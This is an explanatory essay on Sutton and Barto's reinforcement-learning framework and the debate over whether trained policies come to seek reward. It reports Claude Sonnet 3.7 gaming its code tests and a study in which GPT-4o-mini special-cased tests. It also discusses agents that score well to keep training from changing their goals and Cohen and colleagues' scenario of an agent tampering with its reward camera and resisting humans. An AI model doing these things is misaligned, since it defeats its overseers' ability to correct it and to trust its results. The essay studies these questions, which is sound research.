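# The reinforcement learning agent: Sutton and Barto's framework and the debate over whether trained systems seek reward

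## What do Sutton and Barto mean by an agent, an environment and a reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score, called the reward, for what happened, and changes its behaviour to make high scores more likely. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play backgammon, chess and Go, to control robots, and to further train large language models that have already learned to predict text. The field takes much of its vocabulary from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2nd edition, 2018).

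The textbook describes an agent that seeks to maximize reward. Some researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have inferred that systems trained this way may come to pursue reward for its own sake. Others, including Alex Turner in the 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", think this inference rests on a misunderstanding of what reward does in training. Both sides use the textbook's terms, but the meanings of those terms have since shifted.

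### The loop

The book's third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, divides the world in two. The agent is the learner and decision-maker, and the environment is everything else. They interact in numbered steps. At step t the agent receives a description of its situation, the state Sₜ, and picks an action Aₜ. One step later the environment returns a single number, the reward Rₜ₊₁, together with a new state Sₜ₊₁. The resulting record, or trajectory, begins like this:

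S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

The reward for action A₀ is written R₁ because it arrives with the next state, S₁. Steps need not be fixed intervals of time. An action can be low-level, such as applying a voltage to a motor, or high-level, such as deciding whether to go to graduate school.

The function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r if the agent takes action a in state s. It describes the environment completely as long as the state contains everything about the past that affects the future. Sutton and Barto call this condition the Markov property and treat it as a requirement on the state. A problem defined this way is a Markov decision process, or MDP.

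The agent's policy is its rule for choosing, a table or function that gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning methods change the policy in the light of experience, and the standard for a good policy is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. For a task that ends at some step T, such as a game, the return is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + Rₜ₊₂ + … + R_T.

For a task without an end this sum can be infinite, so the book usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

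Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. The environment, and often the policy, involves chance, so the agent's objective is to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

### A robot with a low battery

One of the book's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The agent chooses what the robot does based only on whether the battery is high or low. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery dies during a search, someone has to rescue and fully recharge the robot, and the agent gets a reward of −3.

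Sutton and Barto leave the other quantities as symbols, so suppose that a search brings 2 cans, that waiting brings 1, and that a search on a low battery succeeds with probability 0.6. Then p(low, 2 | low, search) = 0.6 and p(high, −3 | low, search) = 0.4, and the expected immediate reward of searching is

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0.

Waiting earns a reward of 1 and recharging earns 0. An agent with γ = 0 therefore waits, and since waiting leaves the battery low, it keeps waiting forever.

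Now let γ be 0.9, and let a search on a high battery leave it high with probability 0.8. Consider the policy of searching when the battery is high and recharging when it is low, and write H for its expected return starting from a high battery. A low battery is then worth 0.9H, because the robot earns nothing during the trip home and has a full battery one step later. That gives

H = 2 + 0.9 × (0.8H + 0.2 × 0.9H) = 2 + 0.882H,

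so H is about 16.9, and a low battery is worth about 15.3. The same calculation for the other choices, always assuming that the robot searches when the battery is high, gives these figures:

| Choice on a low battery | Expected next reward | Expected discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 10 |
| Search | 0 | 11.25 |
| Recharge | 0 | 15.25 |

Recharging overtakes waiting once γ exceeds 5/9. In the middle row, searching on a low battery beats waiting even though it earns nothing on average at the next step, because a failed search ends with a rescue and a full battery. A designer who set the rescue penalty at 3 to discourage breakdowns might not have expected a rescue to be partly useful to the robot.

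### Where the agent ends

A robot's arm, wheels, sensors and battery are all part of its environment. The rule in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* is that "anything that cannot be changed arbitrarily by the agent" is outside the agent. When the framework is applied to a person, even muscles and bones are part of the environment. The boundary can also change with the problem. A driver's actions might be defined as muscle twitches, pressure on the pedals, or the choice of where to go. The boundary is fixed only when someone has chosen the states, actions and rewards.

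The line between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control. An agent may know exactly how its environment works and still face a hard problem, just as a person can understand a Rubik's cube without being able to solve it. The agent may also know how its reward is computed, but the computation counts as external, even when it happens inside the same machine, because it defines the task, which the agent must not be free to redefine. In their last chapter, Sutton and Barto compare reward to a signal generated inside an animal's brain rather than to an object like food. In their terms, designing a reward signal means designing part of the agent's environment.

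This convention for posing problems puts the reward computation beyond the agent's arbitrary control by definition, but a real machine might still be able to interfere with the hardware or software that computes the reward.

### Can a reward express every goal?

In Sutton and Barto's framework, the agent's goal is expressed through the reward. To teach a robot to walk, researchers have made the reward at each step proportional to the robot's forward motion. For a maze, they often use −1 for each step until the agent exits, and for chess the natural choice is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Sutton and Barto generalize from such cases to the reward hypothesis, which is that we can usefully treat anything we would call a goal or a purpose as maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives.

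Individual reward values mean little on their own. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat rewards as a notation that gets its meaning from the preferences it expresses, so two different sets of numbers can represent the same goal. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ) and changes no decision. In the maze, it can change the agent's decisions, because adding 2 to each step's reward of −1 lets the agent collect more reward by never leaving. The hypothesis then becomes a question with a precise answer, namely whether some reward function reproduces a given ranking of behaviours.

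In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward depends only on the current step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state), not on what came before. Their clearest counterexample is like a robot that alternates between two rooms (the states), each with a red and a green button (the actions). The robot should press one colour in the first room and the other colour in the second, in either order. Suppose that in the second room the reward is r for red and g for green. For red-then-green to beat red-then-red, g must be larger than r. For green-then-red to beat green-then-green, r must be larger than g. Both cannot be true, and changing the rewards in the first room doesn't help, because they are the same on both sides of each comparison.

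If the state also records the last button pressed, a reward for changing colour can express the task. Such tasks also turned up when Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 for each setting. Nearly every setting included some sets that no Markov reward could express. Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists.

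Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, then worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They took a goal to be a preference between prospects, where a prospect is a probability distribution over histories of observations and actions. A Markov reward and a discount can represent such a preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

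- Completeness: the preference ranks any two prospects or declares a tie.
- Transitivity: the ranking has no cycles.
- Independence: mixing both prospects with the same chance of a third leaves their order unchanged.
- Continuity: for any prospect ranked between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.

These four would be enough if the reward could depend on the whole history. The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, is what brings it down to a single step. In terms of the utility u that the first four axioms guarantee, it requires

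u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where t·A means "step t happens, then A follows" and γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. A shared first step may shrink the gap between two futures, but it can't reverse their order. The two-button task needs exactly such a reversal, since red in the first room makes green the better continuation and green makes it the worse one.

Some ordinary goals break the other axioms. Suppose a taxi company wants as many fares as possible, provided that expected accident costs stay under a limit. It prefers a slow plan within the limit to a fast plan that exceeds it. But if each plan is mixed half and half with a third, very safe plan, the averages may both meet the limit, and the company then prefers the fast mixture. This reversal violates the independence axiom. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* works through a similar case and another in which a constraint breaks continuity.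 *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that anyone who accepts the hypothesis has to give up goals whose parts can't be compared or have no common measure. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) concludes that no single reward maximized in expectation can represent an animal's drive to regulate its temperature or blood sugar, because these have lethal limits and the drive therefore works as a minimum to satisfy.

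All of this is consistent with the theorem. The disagreement is about whether a goal that breaks an axiom is confused or is a counterexample to the hypothesis, and we can't settle that with mathematics. The result is fairly reassuring for engineering, because a richer state fixes many of the failures, though constraints are still awkward to handle.

Sutton also co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. This claim is much bolder than the reward hypothesis, because it concerns what pursuing a reward brings about and not just what a reward can express. For example, a squirrel that minimizes hunger needs perception to find nuts, memory to recover them and some social cunning to stop other animals from stealing them. The Go program AlphaZero discovered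 new openings when its only reward was +1 or −1 at the end of each game. A reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022), disputes that a single number is sufficient. The claim in *Reward is enough* is about how an agent must behave to maximize reward in a rich environment, and Silver and colleagues expressly leave aside what goes on inside the agent.

### The textbook's own cautions

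Sutton and Barto recognize that a reward signal may not capture what its designer wants. They advise rewarding the result and leaving the method to the agent, because a chess program rewarded for captures might learn to take pieces and lose the game. Designers often find a workable signal by informal trial and error, they report. In their last chapter, they warn that agents can discover "unexpected ways to make their environments deliver reward", some of them undesirable or dangerous. They add that anyone with experience of reinforcement learning has probably seen this happen, and that the unexpected solution is sometimes better than the one the designer had in mind.

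Sutton and Barto trace the problem to optimization in general and cite older examples of it, including Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom floods the house, and Norbert Wiener's use of the story of the monkey's paw, which grants wishes literally. Because a reward specifies the desired behaviour only indirectly, the designer can't know how well the agent will comply until learning is complete, and the agent may do damage while it is still learning. Their remedies include hard constraints and policies that are sensitive to risk. Both can fall outside the reward hypothesis as Bowling and colleagues formalize it, so the book's safety advice can conflict with its account of goals. Sutton and Barto remain hopeful, and point to control engineers, who have long managed comparable hazards in aircraft and chemical plants.

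Sutton and Barto also write that an agent's goal, by which they mean the reward signal its designer gives it, should not always be the same as the designer's own goal. Computational experiments by Barto and others showed that an agent with limited time, information or computing power can end up closer to the designer's objective if it pursues a different one. In their example from evolution, animals cannot taste nutritional value, so they evolved to like certain flavours, which mostly serves them well. The remark is about the designer's deliberate choice of reward, though readers today could easily take it to be about whether a trained system might acquire goals of its own that differ from the reward.

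### Three things called an "RL agent"

After its examples of a walking robot and a maze, *Finite Markov Decision Processes* generalizes, "The agent always learns to maximize its reward." The meaning of that sentence depends on what "agent" includes.

In Sutton and Barto's textbook, the word "agent" covers the whole learning system. A diagram in the last chapter puts a policy, a value function (an estimate of future return), a model of the world and a planner inside the agent. The policy takes in the state and puts out an action. Reward drives learning in the diagram by changing the policy and the value function, though Sutton and Barto also allow the agent's observations to include the reward. Silver and colleagues likewise define the agent as a function of its entire history, so whatever it learns is part of it. Sutton and Barto don't promise that such an agent will find an optimal policy,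 which is rare in practice. For example, the backgammon program TD-Gammon may play badly in positions that never come up against real opponents.

People now often equate the agent with its policy. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, an introduction for newcomers, calls the policy "essentially the agent's brain" and notes that people commonly use one word in place of the other, as in "The policy is trying to maximize reward." This does little harm while the agent is still learning. But developers now often train a neural network, stop the updates and release the result, which leaves only the policy. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) makes a related criticism of research practice, that methods tuned for a high score in a simulator may be no use to an agent that has to learn after deployment.

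Turner later argued, in *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, against using the word "agent" for trained policies at all. In his view, whether training makes a network more agent-like is an empirical question, which the name of the algorithm does not settle. A commenter on the post distinguished systems by whether they are still learning. A system that keeps updating itself would adapt to a new environment and work towards reward there, but a policy with its updates switched off would not necessarily do so unless it had acquired some ability to learn from reward within its own computation.

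In theoretical work, "RL agent" can also mean an ideal maximizer of expected reward, such as AIXI, a mathematical construction by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that no computer could run. AIXI maximizes expected reward by definition. In the textbook, maximizing expected reward is the purpose of the agent's learning, but the learning may not fully achieve it. The claim that a network maximizes expected reward after its training has ended is a prediction about its behaviour, and it may be false.

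## Does training on reward produce a policy that wants reward?

Reward reaches a policy through the training algorithm. REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy gradient methods, lets the policy act, records each action and the return that followed, and then changes the policy's parameters θ (in a neural network, its weights) by the rule

θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(A|S, θ).

Here π(A|S, θ) is the probability the policy gave to the action A it took in state S, and ∇ log π(A|S, θ) is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. The step size α is a small positive number, and the return G sets how far the weights move. A high return makes the action much more likely in similar situations, a low one makes it slightly more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

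The return multiplies a weight change. The policy need not receive the return as an input, and once the updates stop, later returns do not change the weights. Averaged over many episodes, the updates raise the expected return, which is why the method works. The training process can therefore fairly be described as maximizing reward, or as an attempt to, but this does not settle what the finished policy pursues.

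### One update, worked through

In an invented example, an agent in a video game can go left or right. Each direction's score is the sum of the weights of the features that lie that way. In every training level, the only two features, a coin and the right-hand wall, both lie to the right. Both weights start at 0, so each direction has a probability of 0.50. The agent happens to go right, reaches the coin and gets a return of 1. The step size is 0.5.

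If s is the score of going right minus the score of going left, the probability of going right is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The gradient for each weight is then 1 − 0.50 = 0.5, and each weight rises by

0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The score for going right is now 0.5, and its probability is 0.62.

If the coin is now on the left and the wall is still on the right, both directions score 0.25 and the policy is evenly split. More practice on the old levels would not break the tie, because every reward would raise both weights by the same amount. But real networks learn some features more easily than others. If the wall has an input value of 2 and the coin has a value of 1, the same update adds 1 to the score through the wall and only 0.25 through the coin. In the new level, the policy then heads for the wall with probability 0.68, even though the reward was the same.

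Suppose the network also computes a third feature, a forecast that going this way will produce reward. If the feature's value is 1, its weight also rises by 0.25. REINFORCE neither favours such a forecast nor rules it out, so a lot depends on whether the network already makes one and how much the forecast contributes to the choice of action.

### What Turner claimed

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* concerns this kind of update, and he later added a note limiting the argument to model-free policy gradient methods. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and, when it can have only one, reliably chooses reward over completing the task. This definition is behavioural, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally.

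Turner makes three separate claims. The most modest is that training a policy on reward does not by definition make it pursue reward, and the update rule is enough to establish this. The second is that a reward function does not represent a goal at all. A utility function measures how good outcomes are, whereas reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". His best example is reward shaping, in which designers reward intermediate steps that they don't value in themselves. The boldest claim is a prediction that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not primarily value reward, though he expects them to have some secondary interest in it.

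To support the prediction, Turner describes someone going out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and the brain's learning process strengthens whatever thoughts led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to see my friends". Few of these thoughts are about reward. Someone who went out thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" would have that thought strengthened instead, and could over time come to care about reward itself. Turner accepts that this could happen but sees no reason to expect it by default. In 2022 he argued that early thoughts about reward were no more likely than thoughts about the colour of the walls, but he later withdrew this argument for language models.

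Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" to strip the word of its pleasant associations. In another example, a person trains an AI to put away trash by pressing a reward button whenever it succeeds. If the AI works out that the button updates its mind, it still has no obvious reason to want to press it. Its training has strengthened thoughts about trash, and pressing the button would only make it more likely to press the button again.

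The examples show how an agent could earn reward without caring about it, but not how often this happens, because Turner chose which thoughts came before the reward. In a footnote to the essay, he guesses that most people, unless they were really hungry, would take the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. This complicates the pizza case because it looks rather like the choice a reward optimizer makes, although Turner adds that he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's learning signal.

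Turner recommended working on producing good cognition inside the agent rather than looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximize. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who had made a milder version of Turner's argument in *AGI Safety from First Principles*, thought this went too far. He replied that better rewards are one of the few tools developers have for shaping cognition, and that if we reward agents for lying, we should expect them to be less honest. Turner agreed about such obvious cases but doubted that anyone knew how to predict the effect of subtler improvements to rewards.

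### Selection, exploration and self-protection

Training selects policies that get high reward, but Turner argues that such policies need not aim at reward. His example is evolution, which selected for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, an organism's success in passing on its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives), yet people don't spend their lives trying to maximize it. He adds that selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

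Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, was not persuaded by the essay. In a comment, he agreed that training won't find perfect policies, but argued that a policy that understands the world and picks the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outscore one that merely tries to do the task. He considered this a strong reason to expect the first kind. He also thought the human analogy was weak, because human brains seem to do much more than search for reward, and people do have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, which further selection would strengthen. Turner replied that a policy's higher score may explain why training should arrive at it, but not what would cause training to get there.

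Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), puts the burden of proof on optimists like Turner. Cotra argues that anyone who expects a powerful model not to do whatever earns the most reward in training is claiming to know a particular way in which training consistently fails to produce that behavior. She would want researchers to guess such failures correctly many times before relying on one.

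The evolution example shows that a system selected for something need not pursue it, but it provides little evidence about how likely such a system is to do so. The red-object argument works only while reward and task success coincide. If a grader sometimes rewards failed work, predicting reward guides the policy correctly in those cases and caring about the task does not, so the updates no longer reinforce the two equally.

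Turner next argues that proofs of optimality don't apply to real agents, because the proofs assume much more thorough exploration than such agents can manage. Some reinforcement learning methods are proven to reach an optimal policy. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of the estimated value of each state and repeatedly passes value back to the states that lead there, so that even a distant reward eventually affects the first step towards it. If such a guarantee applied to people, Turner writes, they would have to go and get a sufficiently rewarding drug even if it were on the other side of the world. But a real agent that tried every action would soon kill itself, and one that never presses its own reward button gets no update from pressing it.

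Christiano replied that unless designers take extraordinary pains to make the reward signal perfect, reward and task completion diverge in the course of ordinary work, without the agent having to discover anything exotic. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might be motivated, took a position between the two and would have softened Turner's claim from "won't" to "won't necessarily". He thought that after its first few rewards, an agent might come to like the task, the reward or both. A clever agent that liked the task might then deliberately avoid situations in which the two diverge, as people avoid addictive drugs.

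Turner relies on this kind of avoidance himself. An AI that cares about trash and understands its own training can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button, and the trash would stay where it is, so it doesn't press it. Quintin Pope, who developed the essay's ideas with Turner, remarked that the AI would probably still want control of the button, to prevent updates it didn't endorse. He classed this as seeking power rather than reward.

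For this to work, the agent must already have stable goals other than reward, predict how updates will change it, and have some control over what it experiences. Even then, it may seek reward rather than avoid it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), an influential analysis of when trained models become optimizers and what objectives they acquire, describes agents that score well in training so that the training won't alter their goals. A commenter on Turner's essay noticed that the two accounts differ on an agent that likes raspberries but would get more reward for blueberries. The agent avoids the blueberries in Turner's account and collects them in the other.

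The discussion that followed attributed the difference to what an update acts on. If training keeps or discards whole policies, as evolution does with genomes, a policy protects itself by scoring as high as it can. If each update instead strengthens the particular motives behind a rewarded action, a policy protects its motives by earning reward only for things it already values. REINFORCE changes weights a little at a time, which is closer to the second case, but an update can also strengthen a motive such as "score well now to keep my goals".

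### Who held the view that Turner attacked?

Turner names Sutton and Barto among those who expect trained policies to be reward optimizers. This reading is doubtful because the agent in their textbook is the whole learning system, not just the policy. Ngo made the general point in the comments, where he proposed distinguishing the algorithm's optimization target from the policy's. He predicted that reinforcement learning researchers would mostly give sensible answers if asked in those terms. He argued by analogy that the fact that humans do not optimize genetic fitness does not show that biologists misunderstand evolution when they describe it as optimizing fitness. Turner had cited *Reward is enough* as evidence that the field was confused. After this exchange he conceded that he had misread part of it, though he still thought Sutton and his co-authors had missed the key points.

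*Two notions of a goal* (2025) similarly distinguishes the "target states" that a learned policy pursues from the "success metric" that the reward function supplies.

The central idea also had precedents. Drexler devoted a short section (18) of *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) to the claim that reinforcement learning systems are not equivalent to reward-seeking agents. In Drexler's account, rewards guide the training system and are not a source of value for the agents it produces. When a reader pointed this out, Turner acknowledged that Drexler had made the points well before he did. Turner's essay cites *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), which distinguishes a system that reward has optimized from one that is optimizing for reward.

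Two people who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* told Turner that the paper already contained his basic point and that most serious alignment researchers understood it. Turner objected that the paper still calls the reward function an "objective", which one of the two considered a difference in terminology. A designer can use a reward to express a goal, an idea that Bowling and colleagues make precise, but the resulting policy can have a different goal.

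Turner's best evidence that the mistake was real is his account of a talk by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Turner says Bengio presented slides claiming that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers and was incredulous when Turner disagreed. Bengio then disagreed with the essay too. A reader suspected Bengio had only meant that the training process searches for a policy with maximal reward. Turner was fairly sure Bengio was talking about trained policies in new situations, but also reported that Bengio later seemed to back away from the claim. We have only Turner's side of the conversation, so we can't tell how much they disagreed.

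The AI safety researcher Olli Järviniemi reviewed the essay and praised it for correcting people, himself included, who took reward to be the target by definition or by design. He later retracted the review, then reinstated it with a clarification. He wrote that reward-seeking is fully compatible with the essay's main point and that he considers various forms of it very likely. His example was Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model that sometimes gamed the tests meant to check its code. It seems right to separate the essay's modest claim that reward is not the target by definition or by design, which holds, from its prediction about what trained systems will seek, which needs evidence about particular systems.

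### Goals that the reward leaves open

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They still avoided obstacles and enemies competently, but they pursued something other than the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

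Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict which goal an agent will end up with. Their agents saw small mazes as images and earned +1 for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape and −0.1 for every other step. They trained twelve agents on a single object, then trained copies of these on a second object, for 108 agents in all. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and counted how often it reached each one first, with 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs.

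Training had not specified how the agents should choose between two objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used the Elo system from chess to give each object one score per agent. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. After training on a second object, agents still valued features of their first object that the second lacked.

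To explain the pattern, Brown and Young simulated a policy gradient on just ten numbers, one for each colour or shape, in place of the network's 4.8 million weights. An object's value in this model is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the value of the rewarded object to a fixed level. Many combinations of feature values reach that level and do equally well in training. The simulation settles on the one closest to where it started. Suppose, for illustration, that the level is 2 and that all features are equally easy to learn:

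| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the middle row, red already supplies half of the required value when the second stage begins, so the cross gains only 0.5. The agent would prefer a blue diamond to a blue cross, even though its latest rewards all came from crosses. The real agents showed the same tendencies, with a feature common to both objects growing stronger and the new feature gaining much less than it otherwise would have.

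The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature to affect the value of another. With 57 shared settings, it fitted 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects in the maze. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the variation.

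This is good evidence that agents trained on the same reward can end up with different goals, and that their training history helps determine which ones. The evidence comes from one kind of network, one algorithm and simple mazes, with a single run for each training sequence. The agents also could not choose between an object and the reward itself, so the study does not test for reward optimizers in Turner's sense.

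Language models write out reasoning before they answer, so researchers can test whether training on a good answer also strengthens the reasoning that preceded it. Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, with Turner as a mentor, tested this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems that each came with one incorrect test. To pass every test, the model had to "special-case" its code, which means writing in the wrong answer for that test's input. Instructions at the top of the prompt encouraged this, and the model did it in 28% of its attempts.

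Azarbal and colleagues then threw out every answer that special-cased a test, checked the rest by hand, and trained the model on the 146 honest answers that remained. This resembles REINFORCE with a return of 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a hack. But they also removed the encouraging instructions from the training prompts. The resulting model special-cased tests significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. A model trained on honest answers with the instructions left in place did so less often.

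The honest answers had often followed suspicious reasoning. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In some, it considered a workaround but then wrote correct code. The altered training also made GPT-4o special-case more often. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini started with high rates of special-casing. Their rates fell after the altered training, but were still higher than after ordinary training on the same answers.

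Turner considered the result support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that lead to it. The result does suggest that rewarding only good answers isn't enough to determine what a model learns. But several commenters raised another explanation, that training a model without an instruction on text it wrote under that instruction teaches it to behave as if the instruction were still there. Azarbal and colleagues did not train a model on the answers alone, so it remains unclear how much of the effect came from the written reasoning. They also thought this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack their tests.

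One commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* argued that an update that makes the words of a line of reasoning more likely need not strengthen the computation that originally produced them, because the update may work through whatever change in the network is easiest. Turner had already edited his essay in November 2022 to remove the general statement that reward reinforces the computations preceding it. He wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

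The effect also works in reverse. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026) describes a method in which the model answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then trains on those answers as though the instructions had permitted it. Even when the training signal mistakenly rewarded bad behaviour, the method kept models from learning to write code that works only on the tests, overwrite the code that evaluates them, or flatter users.

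## When could training produce a policy that seeks reward?

A policy is reward-seeking if it chooses actions according to what it believes the grader rewards, where the grader is the program, model or person that scores its output. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates this from reward hacking, which means getting high reward through behaviour the designers did not intend. A coding model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass the tests, because it expects a high score, is both seeking reward and hacking it. If it holds back because it expects the grader to catch the trick, it is still seeking reward, though it behaves as the designers wanted. A program for a boat-racing game hacked its reward by driving in circles to collect points, but it was not seeking reward, because it had no concept of a grader.

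A policy can value reward as an end or pursue it as a means to something else. The raspberry-loving agent does the latter when it collects blueberries so that training won't change its preferences. During training, it may behave just like an agent that values reward as an end. The two differ once the raspberry-lover learns that the updates have stopped, because it then has no reason to pick blueberries. Turner's "reward optimizer" is a narrower concept than reward-seeking because it covers only agents that reliably give up the task for the reward.

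"Reward" can also mean several things here. A model might think about what the grader wants, what will change its weights, or what number is stored in some part of the computer's memory. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay on when reward-seeking should emerge, deliberately doesn't specify which. It also allows for a reward-seeker that behaves well in unfamiliar situations, for example by working out what a good grader would reward there.

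### Agents that plan towards reward

Some agents seek reward because a programmer wrote that into the way they choose actions. AIXI, the ideal agent mentioned earlier, considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far. It values a plan π by the formula

V(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q, π),

where the sum runs over those programs q, ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and R(q, π) is the total future reward if q describes the world and the agent follows π. A program one bit shorter counts twice as much. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, observes what happens and repeats the calculation.

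Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently capable planner of this general kind would interfere with the source of its reward. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Two explanations fit everything the agent has seen, that reward is the number on the box and that reward is the number the camera sees. Their argument has six premises:

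- The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about its environment.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of finding things out.
- It has no large built-in bias towards the box explanation.
- An experiment to tell the two explanations apart costs little.
- If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
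- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat weaker opponents at a game that it is possible to win.

This example, with invented numbers, shows how the early premises work together. Suppose 1,000 steps remain and ordinary work earns a reward of 0.6 per step, or 600 in total. The agent can spend one step holding a sheet of paper marked "1" in front of the camera. If reward depends on the box, the agent earns nothing for that step and returns to work, finishing with 599.4. If reward depends on the camera, the agent leaves the paper in place and earns 1,000. The experiment raises expected reward if the agent gives the camera explanation a probability above about 0.15%.

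With the last two premises, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that the trick with the sheet of paper would probably end in catastrophe. People would want to take the paper away, so the agent has reason to stop them, and it can always make its future reward a little more secure by using more energy and materials.

Sutton and Barto's boundary rule does not prevent this. The camera is outside the agent, as the rule requires, but a robot that can hold up a sheet of paper can control what the camera reads. In the MDP, "paper in front of the camera" is a state with a reward of 1, and an agent that maximizes return will go there.

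Turner replies that real training does not converge to AIXI. A trained network chooses actions using whatever computations the updates have produced in its weights, and more data or a bigger network does not by itself turn these into AIXI's rule of comparing plans by their predicted reward. This seems right, and it means the 2022 argument applies to a trained policy only if training has already produced a planner that aims at reward.

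### Can a simple algorithm train a planner?

In a 2023 note, Turner restricted his essay to model-free policy gradients, methods that adjust a policy directly without using a model of the environment to plan. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, objected that this class of algorithms is narrow and that humans and advanced AI systems also plan.

Gwern and Turner disagreed about AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. Gwern argued that the search directly optimizes the reward, because with enough search the true results of games correct any mistakes in the network's evaluations. Programs of this type became known for giving up pieces or territory when ahead to make victory safer, because their reward counted wins regardless of margin. Turner answered that AlphaZero relies mostly on learned evaluations, and that searching with these does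 not make it seek the reward signal rather than something that accompanied the signal in the past, such as winning.

We can't tell from AlphaZero whether training produces a policy that seeks reward. It searches in a model of the game, which contains no computer or reward signal to tamper with, so winning and getting the reward always go together.

Gwern's more interesting objection was that a policy gradient can train a policy that itself learns from reward. Given two levers, a simple network that receives no input learns to pull the left one because it gives reward. If the developers stop updating the network and then switch the reward to the right lever, it keeps pulling the left one. Suppose they instead use the same method to train a network with memory, switching the rewarded lever often and including past rewards in the network's input. Even after its weights are frozen, this network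 responds to a switch by pulling the unrewarded lever a few times and then changing to the rewarded one.

To see why it might take about five failures, suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%. A failure is then four times as likely if the levers have been swapped as if they haven't. If the odds of a recent swap start at 1 to 1,000, five failures in a row multiply them by 4⁵ = 1,024 and make a swap slightly more likely than not. A network that has learned to behave this way is following reward even though REINFORCE, the algorithm that trained it, contains no model of the levers.

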